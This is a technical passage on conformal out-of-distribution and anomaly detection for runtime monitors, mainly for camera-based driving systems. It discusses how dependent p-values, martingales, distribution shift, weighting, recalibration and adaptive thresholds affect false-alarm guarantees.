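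An engineer can keep the ten copies and still have a fair bet for each frame by averaging the ten factors instead of multiplying them. Each factor averages 1, so their mean also averages 1, however strongly the factors depend on one another. If all ten p-values are 0.01, the frame's factor is 5. Averaging the ten reconstruction errors into one score is also valid, provided each calibration image gets ten copies too.

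### Other gaps between the alarm and the guarantee

The deep SVDD detector has a similar problem because its ten p-values come from ten consecutive frames. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that these frames are not independent, but argue that a short window is roughly exchangeable if the camera is fast enough for consecutive frames to differ mainly by random noise. The frames might then be exchangeable with one another, but not with calibration images from other scenes. All ten show the same stretch of road, so if that stretch is unusual, all ten p-values are small.

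In the 2022 article, the researchers chose the window length from the correlation between scores at different times. In the braking experiment, the average correlation fell below 0.1 for time scales above nine frames, so they used a window of ten. Adjacent frames within that window can still be strongly correlated. The same objection applies to the divergence detector that Ramakrishna and colleagues built, which multiplies evidence from 20 successive images.

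A fixed calibration set causes a subtler problem, even if every frame is independent. Bates and colleagues found that p-values from a shared calibration set depend on one another. This also affects martingales, which can accumulate the small bias from an unlucky set for as long as they run. For nearly half of all calibration sets, the mixture martingale would eventually pass any threshold on normal data. With 2,040 calibration images and a set that is unlucky by one standard deviation, the martingale would typically reach 100 after about half an hour of video. Hennhöfer and colleagues therefore describe their martingales with a fixed calibration set as illustrative, and note that Ville's bound requires each new factor to average at most 1 given everything that came before.

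The published formula also leaves out the ones added to the numerator and denominator of the p-value, so a single p-value of zero can make the total infinite. A normal frame has a 1 in 2,041 chance of getting a zero, which works out to about one every 100 seconds of video. With the 127 images and ten frames a second of the painted-line experiment, it would happen about every 13 seconds. Adding the ones limits the factor for κ = 0.5 to about 22.6 with the larger set and 5.7 with the smaller.

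Finally, Cai and Koutsoukos chose the thresholds by searching over trial runs for settings with an average delay below 25 frames. They describe no separate runs for this search. If they tuned and tested on the same 200 runs, the error counts are probably too favourable. The sample is also small, since the 108 normal runs last about seven seconds each, or less than 13 minutes in total. Even without any tuning, zero false alarms in 108 runs would only show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 2.7% of normal runs raise one. A rate of 2.7% would mean a false alarm about every four minutes of normal driving.

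The conformal proof therefore covers only one step of these detectors. With one added to both the numerator and the denominator of the p-value, a single p-value from a randomly chosen normal frame is at most ε with probability at most ε, provided the frame is exchangeable with the calibration images. The final alarm depends on a product of dependent p-values and on thresholds found by trial. Its false-alarm rate and delay are experimental results for one simulator.

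The journal version adds some evidence from real roads. The researchers trained on images from one motorway drive in cloudy weather, then tested on 50 normal clips and 50 unfamiliar ones from a sunny residential drive, each 20 seconds long. Neither detector raised a false alarm, and at most one unfamiliar clip went undetected at any setting. But all the unfamiliar clips came from one drive, so they are little more than a single example of a new environment.

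### Testing a whole window

A detector can also score a short stretch of video as one input. *CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) does this with windows of 16 frames. As in the image detector iDECODe, a network learns from normal data to recognise how an input has been changed. Here the window may be doubled in speed, shuffled, fully reversed, reversed only in its second half, or left as it was.

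1. Pick one of the five alterations at random, apply it to the new window, and use the network's error in recognising it as the score.
2. Compare this score with the scores of calibration windows, and compute the conformal p-value.
3. Repeat the procedure n times with fresh random alterations.
4. Combine the n p-values with Fisher's method, and flag the window if the result is below ε.

The detector takes only one random window from each calibration drive, to keep the calibration windows independent. This assumes the drives are independent, which is far more plausible than assuming the frames are.

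This design can detect errors that don't show in any single frame. If a camera freezes and keeps sending the same picture, each frame looks normal, but the network can't distinguish a reversed window from the original. The table gives the AUROCs of four detectors on simulated drives to which the researchers added fog, snow or darkness with image-editing software.

| Change | VAE reconstruction (Cai and Koutsoukos) | VAE divergence (Ramakrishna and colleagues) | Optical flow (Feng and colleagues) | CODiT |
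|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 52.0% | 41.0% | 86.1% | 99.7% |
| Snow | 53.2% | 97.5% | 95.9% | 96.7% |
| Night | 50.9% | 95.6% | 75.1% | 98.9% |

The reconstruction detector detected all 92 rainy braking runs but was hardly better than chance here. Its success with one kind of weather in one simulator evidently doesn't carry over to another.

Kaur and colleagues prove that CODiT flags a normal window with probability at most ε, assuming that the n p-values are independent. The alterations are independent, but all n p-values come from the same window, so treating them as independent is the same mistake as with the ten decoded copies. With 13 calibration drives and n = 20, as in the weather experiment, Fisher's method at a nominal 5% level would flag about 21% of normal windows if all 20 p-values were identical.

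The dependence may be much weaker in practice. In a separate experiment with n = 5, the average false-alarm rate matched ε at levels from 5% to 50%. But that experiment calibrated on all 862 overlapping windows from 34 drives, so it didn't test the procedure in the proof. Summing the n errors into one score before calibration, as iDECODe does, would make the guarantee for a single window exact.

Even an exact result would cover only one window. Kaur and colleagues explain that a guarantee for a sequence would require an independent calibration set for every window, which they consider too slow for real-time use, so they reuse the same sets.

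### Calibrating on whole episodes

To control false alarms over a whole drive, an engineer can treat the drive as one example and use its highest frame score as the drive's score. If a new normal drive is exchangeable with the calibration drives, the ordinary proof applies to these maximum scores, however strongly the frames within each drive depend on one another.

With 19 clean episodes and ε at 5%, the detector raises an alarm only when a frame scores higher than all 19 episode maxima. The probability of any false alarm during a new normal episode is at most 5%. As with Laxhammar and Falkman's ship tracks, the highest score so far never falls, so the detector doesn't have to wait until the episode ends to raise an alarm.

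The same method can repair the braking detectors. The engineer can take the highest CUSUM value or log-martingale in each clean run, instead of the highest raw score, and set the threshold τ from these maxima. The p-values need not be independent, because the calibration runs contain the same dependence as a new run. The engineer must fix N and δ without using the calibration runs. With 108 fresh normal runs and ε at 5%, τ would be the fifth-largest maximum, and the chance of a false alarm in a new run would be 5/109, or 4.6%.

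If each calibration example is a whole episode, a false-alarm limit of 1% requires at least 99 episodes, even if each contains thousands of frames. With only 19, the false-alarm rate varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of almost five percentage points. The episodes must also match future drives in length and conditions, since a three-hour drive has far more chances of a high score than a seven-second braking run. A single odd traffic sign can determine an episode's maximum score, so the threshold may be too high to detect moderate changes.

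Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, also calibrate on whole episodes, but they limit missed faults instead of false alarms. In their simulation, a network steers an aircraft along a runway using camera images. They trained the network on 40,000 images from clear mornings and tested it at other times of day and in rain and snow. A fault occurs when the network misjudges the aircraft's heading by more than 7 degrees or its distance from the centre line by more than 1.3 metres. The detector's score is an autoencoder's reconstruction error, and the aircraft stops when the detector raises an alarm.

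The researchers recorded 100 calibration runs. For each run with a fault, they kept only the score from when the fault first occurred. This leaves one score per run, so the scores are independent even though the frames are not. They set the threshold low enough that the probability of missing a fault in a new run is at most δ + 1/(m + 1), where δ is the chosen risk and m is the number of calibration runs with a fault.

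In 900 test runs, the share of missed faults stayed within this bound at every setting. False alarms were close to zero even when the bound was as low as 5%. With the bound at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway, and more than 80% of the runs the detector stopped would otherwise have ended in failure.

Sinha and colleagues could give this guarantee of detection because they had examples of the faults they wanted to detect, from the same mix of weather as the test runs. In other conditions, the bound gets worse by an amount that depends on how much the new faults differ from the recorded ones, and nobody can know that amount in advance.

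### Ranking each input among its predecessors

P-values computed from the same fixed calibration set are dependent. A detector can avoid this by ranking each new score among all the scores so far and then adding it to the list. If the scores are exchangeable, the newest is equally likely to have any rank, whatever order the earlier ones came in. If random numbers are used to spread each p-value evenly within its rank, the p-values are exactly independent and uniform, so Ville's inequality holds exactly for a martingale built from them.

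*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) uses online p-values to monitor whether a model's predictions remain reliable. The model must predict a full probability distribution. Once the true outcome is known, the monitor computes the share of that distribution below it and ranks this number among the earlier ones to get a p-value. It then bets according to a histogram of past p-values, so it can learn to exploit any lasting pattern.

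A change could occur at any time, so the monitor divides its starting money among gamblers who begin at different steps. The gambler who begins at step s gets a share of 1/(s(s + 1)), and the shares add up to 1. Ville's inequality therefore applies to the gamblers' combined money, so an alarm threshold of 20 keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm at or below 5%.

Farran tested the monitor on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 observations before a change and 2,500 after it. The monitor raised false alarms in 3.8% of streams and detected the change in all the others. ADWIN, an established method that compares older and newer data within an adjustable window, was faster, raised false alarms in 0.9% of streams, and detected the change in 99.1%. But its guarantee covers each window separately, so its false-alarm probability can grow as the stream gets longer.

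| Kind of change | Average delay, Farran's monitor | Average delay, ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden, affecting all inputs | 77 observations | 27 |
| Gradual, affecting all inputs | 189 | 27 |
| Spreading in stages from part of the input range | 1,919 | 115 |

At 20 frames a second, 77 observations would take almost four seconds, too long for emergency braking. The monitor also needs true outcomes, and a car can't check its distance estimate against the real distance without another sensor. Ranking nonconformity scores instead would remove this requirement. But observations from after the change would still join the list, so the new conditions would gradually come to look normal, and a monitor that doesn't detect the change soon may never detect it.

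Online p-values still require an exchangeable stream. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, measured what happens when the stream isn't exchangeable, using models that forecast the next 96 steps of a time series. Successive forecasts share 95 of their 96 target values, much as overlapping windows of video share most of their frames. The researchers ran a martingale with a permitted false-alarm probability of 5% in a simulation where the data distribution never changed. It crossed its threshold in two or three of 60 runs when each forecast had fresh random noise, as Ville's inequality allows, but in 58 or 59 of 60 when the targets overlapped.

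Using only every 96th forecast removed the overlap and restored the guarantee in this simulation, as long as the scoring rule stayed fixed. On real data, such as electricity use and traffic, the full martingale crossed its threshold in all 180 runs. Thinning the scores in the same way reduced the share of crossings from 63–67% to 3–4%, when Han and colleagues counted every possible starting point separately. They present this as an observation because successive values in real data may depend on each other over longer periods.

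Spacing out the frames has the same limit in video. Frames half a second apart may no longer show the same traffic sign, but they still share the weather, the road and any dirt on the lens. Using fewer frames also delays the alarm. With two frames a second and a threshold of 100, even three p-values of 0.01 in a row would take at least a second to arrive.

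## What happens when normal data change?

A calibration set describes normal inputs as they were when it was collected. Those inputs can change later, for example when the seasons change, the lens gets dirty or the manufacturer fits a different camera. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) lists changes in the environment, changes in operators' behaviour and ageing hardware as reasons why old thresholds stop matching current conditions. New normal inputs are then no longer exchangeable with the calibration examples, so the false-alarm guarantee no longer applies.

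### Harmful and harmless shifts

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) call a shift in the data harmful if it makes a model perform significantly worse, and benign if it doesn't. They argue that a warning system should ignore benign shifts, because nobody needs to intervene or retrain the model.

An OOD score alone can't show whether a change in the data is harmful. At a rain level of 30, the braking car's distance network makes dangerous errors. If an engineer replaced it with a network trained on rain up to 50, the same weather would be harmless. An autoencoder trained on the original images would give the same scores in both cases, because its scores depend only on the images. Worn brakes may also make the car stop too late without changing the scores, because every image still looks normal.

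*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) found the same problem in tabular data such as bank-marketing and credit-default records. On four datasets, the shift lowered the model's accuracy by less than the study's threshold for harm of about 4.8 percentage points. Yet five standard scores, including nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis distance, all separated the new data from the old with an AUROC of at least 0.9.

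Determining whether a change in the data is harmful requires information about the model's errors. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) raises an alarm when there is enough evidence that the average error has risen more than a chosen tolerance above its normal level. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) trains a second model to estimate the first model's errors when the true answers aren't available, although the second model may also be unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. An engineer who has only an OOD score must decide in advance which changes to tolerate.

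### How far the false-alarm rate can rise

Suppose the scores of normal data follow a standard normal distribution and the calibration set is large. With ε at 5%, the threshold is 1.645. If a slightly dirty lens raises the average score by half a standard deviation, the threshold is 1.145 above the new average, and the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 12.6%.

False alarms increase by a larger factor when the threshold is stricter. With ε at 0.1%, the same change raises the false-alarm rate to 0.48%, almost five times the intended rate. At 20 frames a second, that means a false alarm about every 10 seconds instead of every 50.

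A fall in the scores is harder to notice. If the average drops by half a standard deviation, the false-alarm rate falls to 1.6%, which looks like an improvement. But the detection rate also falls, from 91% to 80%, if OOD scores start with an average of 3 and the same spread, and drop by the same amount.

A general bound uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Once the calibration set is fixed, "the detector flags this input" is an event. Its probability under the new normal distribution can exceed its probability under the old one by at most the total variation distance d. Averaging over calibration sets gives

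false-alarm rate after the change ≤ ε + d.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) gives this argument for prediction sets. In the example, the two bell curves cross at 0.25, halfway between their averages. A score exceeds 0.25 with probability 40.1% before the change and 59.9% after it, so d is about 0.20. The bound is therefore 25%, about twice the actual rate of 12.6%. It is loose because it holds for every possible threshold, and the full increase of 20 points occurs only at a threshold of 0.25.

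*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general bound that allows every calibration example to come from a different distribution. It compares the data with a copy in which the new example and a calibration example are swapped. A swap changes two positions, so for independent examples each comparison can contribute up to 2d − d². In the example, that would add 36 points instead of 20. The simpler bound is better when all the calibration examples come from one distribution.

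The distance between scores can be much smaller than the distance between images. If a new camera has one dead pixel that is always black, a computer could tell almost every new image from an old one, so the distance between images is close to 1 and the bound is useless, even though the scores may hardly change. Barber and colleagues therefore also state their bound for scores, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that turning data into scores never increases the distance.

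Even the distance between score distributions can exaggerate the effect of a change in normal data. Suppose a software update rounds new scores to three decimal places but leaves the stored calibration scores unrounded. The two distributions then have a total variation distance of 1, though almost every decision stays the same. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance depends only on the probability that a score exceeds each threshold t, and here it is tiny. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) uses this distance to derive bounds that are generally tighter.

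### A threshold with a safety margin

An engineer who knows an upper limit on the shift can allow for it by lowering ε. If the total variation distance will never exceed 4 percentage points, setting ε to 1% keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%. This method doesn't work if the distance could be at least as large as the permitted false-alarm rate. If it could reach 20 points, for example, no positive ε would guarantee a rate of at most 5%.

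An engineer who knows more about the change can set a better threshold. If the engineer knows that the distribution of scores will keep its shape and that its average will rise by at most half a standard deviation, a threshold of 2.145 gives a false-alarm rate of 1.6% before the change and at most 5% after it. The higher threshold lowers the detection rate for OOD inputs that score 3 on average from 91% to 80%, even if the shift never happens.

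Both methods need a limit on how much normal data will change in the future, and old normal data can't provide one. Someone with a large sample of new normal inputs could estimate the distance between the old and new distributions, but could usually also use that sample to recalibrate.

### Weighted conformal p-values

Covariate shift is a more manageable kind of change, in which familiar kinds of normal input become more or less common. The detector described earlier had false-alarm rates of 1% by day and 41% at night, which averaged 5% because 90% of the images came from daytime. If half of all driving now happens at night, the average rises to 21%, even though neither the day images nor the night images have changed.

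The correction gives each input x a weight, the likelihood ratio

w(x) = (how common x is among new normal inputs) / (how common it was among old ones).

A night image has a weight of 50%/10%, or 5. A day image has a weight of 50%/90%, or about 0.56, so one night image counts as much as nine day images. The weighted conformal p-value replaces counts with sums of weights:

p = (w(x) + total weight of calibration examples scoring at least as high as x) / (w(x) + total weight of all calibration examples).

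If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary formula. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues introduced the weighted method for prediction sets in 2019.

The earlier proof for tied scores also works here, with shares of the total weight in place of shares of the count. Under a shift, the probability that each of the n + 1 inputs is the new one is proportional to its weight, instead of being equal for all of them. The inputs that would get a p-value of at most ε together have at most a fraction ε of the total weight, so the new input is one of them with probability at most ε.

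In the example, this brings the average false-alarm rate back to at most 5%. It doesn't make the rates equal by day and night, which would require calibrating the two groups separately.

Weighting requires the engineer to know the weights and to have included everything that changed. For example, weights based on the time of day can't correct for a dirty lens. This limit can be useful, because the choice of variables determines which changes the detector tolerates. *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2023) describes a test that lets some features change and looks for changes in the rest, given those features. A detector using this approach could tolerate more night driving while still looking for images that are unusual for night driving.

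The calibration data must also overlap with the new data. If the calibration set contains no snowy images, we cannot estimate how normal snowy images would score by reweighting it. Hennhöfer and colleagues formally require every kind of input that can occur in use to have had some probability of occurring in the calibration data.

Weak overlap causes problems too, because a few examples then carry most of the weight. The effective sample size measures this:

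effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

If 204 of the 2,040 calibration images were taken at night, the effective sample size for the new mixture of day and night is about 734. It would fall to about 250 if 90% of driving took place at night.

### False discoveries with weighted p-values

For a batch of inputs, weighting also undermines the usual proof that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate. That proof relies on positive dependence among the p-values, which arises because all the inputs share the same calibration scores. With weights, a p-value may be small because of the calibration examples' weights rather than their scores, and the same weights can make another input's p-value larger. Jin and Candès construct a case in which positive dependence fails.

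Their replacement, weighted conformalized selection, works as follows.

1. For each input j, recompute the other inputs' p-values as if j belonged to the calibration set.
2. Set j's own p-value to zero, run the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure on the batch, and count the inputs it flags.
3. Use that count to set a limit for j's original p-value, and keep j as a candidate if it meets the limit.
4. Remove some candidates, usually with the help of random numbers, so that the final number is consistent with the limits.

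This controls the false discovery rate exactly when the weights are correct. If the estimated weights can be wrong by a factor of up to 1.5 in either direction, the bound grows by a factor of about 2.25, so a target of 10% guarantees only that the rate is at most about 22.5%.

The difference may be small in practice. In an experiment on bank-marketing records, the new procedure and Benjamini–Hochberg disagreed on at most five of about 3,700 test records. Jin and Candès also prove that Benjamini–Hochberg meets its target as the calibration set grows, if the weights are bounded.

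### How weighting can hide an anomaly

An input's own weight appears in the numerator of its p-value. Even if it scores higher than every calibration example, its p-value is

w(x) / (w(x) + total weight of all calibration examples).

With 2,040 calibration images whose weights sum to 2,040, an input with a weight above about 107 can't get a p-value of 5% or less. With ε at 1%, a weight of 21 is enough to prevent an alarm.

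This is dangerous when the weights come from the same stream that the detector monitors. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) describes a common way to estimate these weights. A classifier learns to distinguish calibration examples from new ones. The weight is the odds it gives that an example is new, corrected for the sizes of the two sets.

Suppose 2% of the stream consists of downpour images, which never occur in the calibration set. The classifier might estimate that such an image is 200 times as common in the stream as in the calibration data, and so give it a weight of 200. The image's p-value is then at least 200/2,240, or 8.9%, so the detector can't flag it at the 5% level, however high its score. A classifier that recognised downpour images better would give them larger weights, which would make them even harder to flag. A perfect one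 would give them an infinite weight and a p-value of 1.

Estimating the weights from the whole stream is a mistake, because they should compare only new *normal* inputs with old ones, and the stream also contains OOD inputs. An engineer can instead estimate them from images that someone has checked, or from variables that don't reveal the fault, such as the time. Sometimes the weights follow from how someone chose the data. In an example from Jin and Candès, a bank deliberately balances men and women in its reference set, so it knows how much it over- or undersampled each group.

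Limiting extreme weights also helps. Hennhöfer and Preisach replace weights below the 5th percentile or above the 95th with the values at those percentiles. This lowers the smallest possible p-value, but the weights no longer match the true ratio, so the exact guarantee no longer holds.

### Reweighting in a particle search

*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* reports a large test of weighting on simulated proton collisions. A new particle would produce extra events near a particular mass, so physicists compare a signal region around that mass with neighbouring mass ranges, called sidebands, which contain almost only ordinary background events.

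The researchers trained a decision-tree classifier to separate the two regions by four features of the particle jets, without using the mass. They used the classifier's output as the nonconformity score. They calibrated it on about 380,000 sideband events and applied it to about 62,000 events from the signal region, of which 0.6% were signal.

Among background events in the signal region, 8.7% had p-values of at most 5%. The jet features vary with mass, so ordinary events in the signal region look slightly different from those in the sidebands. The average scores differed only slightly (0.292 compared with 0.283), but with so many events, this difference produced an apparent excess of about 46 standard deviations, almost none of it due to real signal.

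Adding more calibration data didn't help, as the rate stayed near 8.7% whether the calibration set had 100 events or 380,000. The rate was 4.5% when the researchers calibrated on background events from the signal region, but in a real search they couldn't identify those events in advance.

They then estimated weights with a second classifier, which learned to distinguish the two regions using only the score. The rate for background events fell to 5.0%, and the apparent excess fell to 0.2 standard deviations. The correction also made signal harder to detect. The median p-value of signal events rose from 0.049 to 0.087 when 1% of the signal region was signal, and from 0.048 to 0.105 when 5% was. The smallest possible p-value was about 2.4 times as large as without weights.

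This design nearly hides the signal completely, because the weights come from comparing all events in the signal region, including any from a new particle, with the sidebands. If the estimated weights were perfect, the reweighted sideband scores would match the scores in the signal region, and 5% of the region's events would have p-values of at most 5% whether or not it contained a new particle. The method did find a stronger artificial signal, so its estimated weights can't have been perfect. The disappearance of the false excess is therefore good evidence that weighting removes false alarms, but weak evidence that no signal was present.

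### Weighting with little data

Hennhöfer and Preisach tested weighted detection on nine benchmark datasets, with 106 to 5,461 normal examples for training and calibration. They repeated each test 20 times with new random splits. About 5% of the test examples were anomalies, and the target false discovery rate was 10%. In each trial, they chose the best of six detectors on separate validation data, then compared different p-values for that detector.

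The table shows average detection rates on five of the datasets. The randomised version draws the p-value of an extreme input at random between zero and the usual minimum. The smoothed version fits a continuous curve to the weighted calibration scores.

| Dataset | Normal examples | Ordinary | Weighted | Weighted, randomised | Weighted, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WBC | 106 | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 41.7% |
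| WDBC | 178 | 28.0% | 0% | 9.0% | 35.0% |
| Breast Cancer | 222 | 0% | 0% | 4.4% | 26.7% |
| Vowels | 703 | 0% | 0% | 1.4% | 11.7% |
| Musk | 1,482 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Standard weighted p-values led to no detections on these four smaller datasets or on a fifth, Ionosphere. On WBC, even ordinary p-values were too coarse to flag the anomalies. Its test sets had 56 examples, about three of them anomalies. Flagging those would require p-values of at most 0.0054, but the smallest possible was about 0.0093. On WDBC, weighting itself reduced the detection rate from 28% to zero.

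Randomising the p-values allows some detections, but an obvious anomaly can still go undetected because of an unlucky draw. Smoothing worked better and kept the false discovery rate within the target, except for one mild violation. But the guarantee for smoothed p-values holds only in the limit of large samples, so it is weakest for small datasets, where smoothing is most needed.

The researchers split each dataset at random, so there is no shift between old and new normal examples. The experiments therefore measure how much harm weighting does when it is unnecessary, but they don't test how much it helps when normal data change. The results suggest that an engineer with a few hundred examples should have good evidence of a shift before using weights.

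### Recalibrating on recent data

Weights are unnecessary if new normal data are available. An engineer can collect a fresh calibration set, check that its inputs are normal and recompute the threshold without changing the score. The original guarantee then applies again until conditions change.

Automatic recalibration avoids the checking, but it can make the detector treat a lasting anomaly as normal. Suppose a detector uses the last 1,000 frames as its calibration set, with ε at 5% and 20 frames a second. A lasting camera fault gives every frame a higher score than any normal frame. After 50 such frames, or 2.5 seconds, the threshold has risen to the level of the fault's scores. After 50 seconds, faulty frames fill the calibration set, and the detector flags only about 5% of them.

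Leaving flagged frames out of the window creates the opposite problem. The detector then removes the highest-scoring 5% of normal frames before computing its next threshold. If it recalibrates in separate rounds, using only accepted frames each time, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 9.75% and then to 14.3%, even if the normal data haven't changed.

The length of the window also matters. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) presents a method that learns how much weight to give each past observation. The researchers tested it on simulated signals whose average drifted or jumped every 500 steps. The learned weights gave better-calibrated p-values than either weighting the latest 2,000 observations equally or using a fixed set of the first 100. The 2,000-observation window probably performed poorly because it mixes several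 levels of the jumping signal.

Barber and colleagues instead use weights fixed in advance, for example multiplying an observation's weight by 0.99 for each step into the past. If the scores were independent and their distribution moved by a total variation distance of at most 0.0001 per frame, their bound on the false-alarm rate would rise by about 2 percentage points. With 2,040 equally weighted recent frames, it would rise by about 20. The engineer can choose such weights without knowing what will change, as long as recent data resemble the present more closely than old data do. But the 0.99 weights on past observations add up to only 99, so the smallest possible p-value is 1%.

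### Adaptive thresholds

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, changes the alarm rule after every observation. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses a version that adjusts the threshold directly:

new threshold = old threshold + η(alarm − ε),

where "alarm" is 1 if the detector raised an alarm and 0 otherwise, and η sets the speed of adjustment. With ε at 5%, each alarm raises the threshold by 0.95η, and each input without an alarm lowers it by 0.05η.

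Adding up all the changes over T inputs gives

number of alarms − εT = (final threshold − first threshold) / η.

If the threshold stays within a range of width D, the share of inputs that raise an alarm differs from ε by at most D/(ηT). With η = 0.05 and D = 6, the difference is less than 0.2 percentage points after an hour of video. This bound holds for any kind of change, even if the inputs are not independent or exchangeable.

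However, it limits the share of alarms among all inputs, not just among normal ones. If every image became OOD and the threshold adapted to their scores, the detector would still flag only about 5% of them. Because the limit applies only on average, there can also be long periods with too many alarms, followed by periods with too few. When the method adjusts prediction sets, it counts errors that can be checked once the true answer is known, but in OOD detection there is usually no feedback on which alarms were false.

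Atarmla calculates how many extra alarms a fault can cause before the threshold adapts to it. If a fault raises every score by δ, the total number of extra alarms settles to within 1 of δ/η, however long the fault lasts. With η = 0.05 and δ = 3, the fault causes about 60 extra alarms, and then the alarm rate returns to normal.

A slow fault is even harder to notice. If scores rise steadily by c per frame, the alarm rate rises by only c/η, as long as the threshold can rise as fast as the scores. With c = 0.0005, the alarm rate goes from 5% to 6%. After ten minutes at 20 frames a second, the scores have risen by 6, twice as much as in the sudden fault, but the alarm rate is still 6%. A smaller η makes both faults easier to see, but the detector then takes longer to adjust to harmless changes.

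No method of combining evidence, including martingales, can remove this conflict. If a detector must tolerate every drift of up to v per frame, a fault that raises the scores by v per frame looks the same as a permitted drift, so the detector can flag it no more often than it flags normal data. Atarmla extends the argument to faults of up to 2v per frame. If normal scores are falling by v per frame while a fault raises them by 2v, the result looks like a permitted rise of v. To tell the fault from the drift, the engineer needs other information, such as readings from a second sensor or a record of when someone cleaned the lens.

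### Outliers in the calibration set

Fresh calibration data may contain OOD inputs that nobody noticed. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, show that such contamination usually lowers the false-alarm rate. Outliers tend to have high scores, so they raise the threshold.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 calibration examples are outliers that score higher than any normal input. With ε at 5%, the threshold is the 50th-largest score, which is the 30th-largest among the 980 normal examples. The higher threshold lowers the false-alarm rate from 5% to 3.1%, but it also lowers the detection rate.

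Outliers with unusually low scores can raise the false-alarm rate, but only slightly. If all 20 scored below every normal example, the rate would be 5.1%. Contamination therefore mainly makes outliers harder to detect. The particle-physics study measured this effect by adding an artificial signal. When the researchers also added 5% as many signal events to each neighbouring calibration range, the signal stood out by 7.4 standard deviations after a correction for searching several mass ranges. With 30%, it stood out by 4.9.

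Deleting the highest calibration scores is risky. If all 1,000 examples were normal, removing the top 20 would raise the false-alarm rate to 6.9%. Bashari and colleagues instead have a person label some of the highest-scoring examples, perhaps 50, and remove only the confirmed outliers. In their tests on real data, this improved detection without raising the false-alarm rate above its target. It helped most when ε was low and the calibration set contained few outliers. The method requires someone who can recognise outliers by inspection, but it doesn't require an estimate of how many there are.
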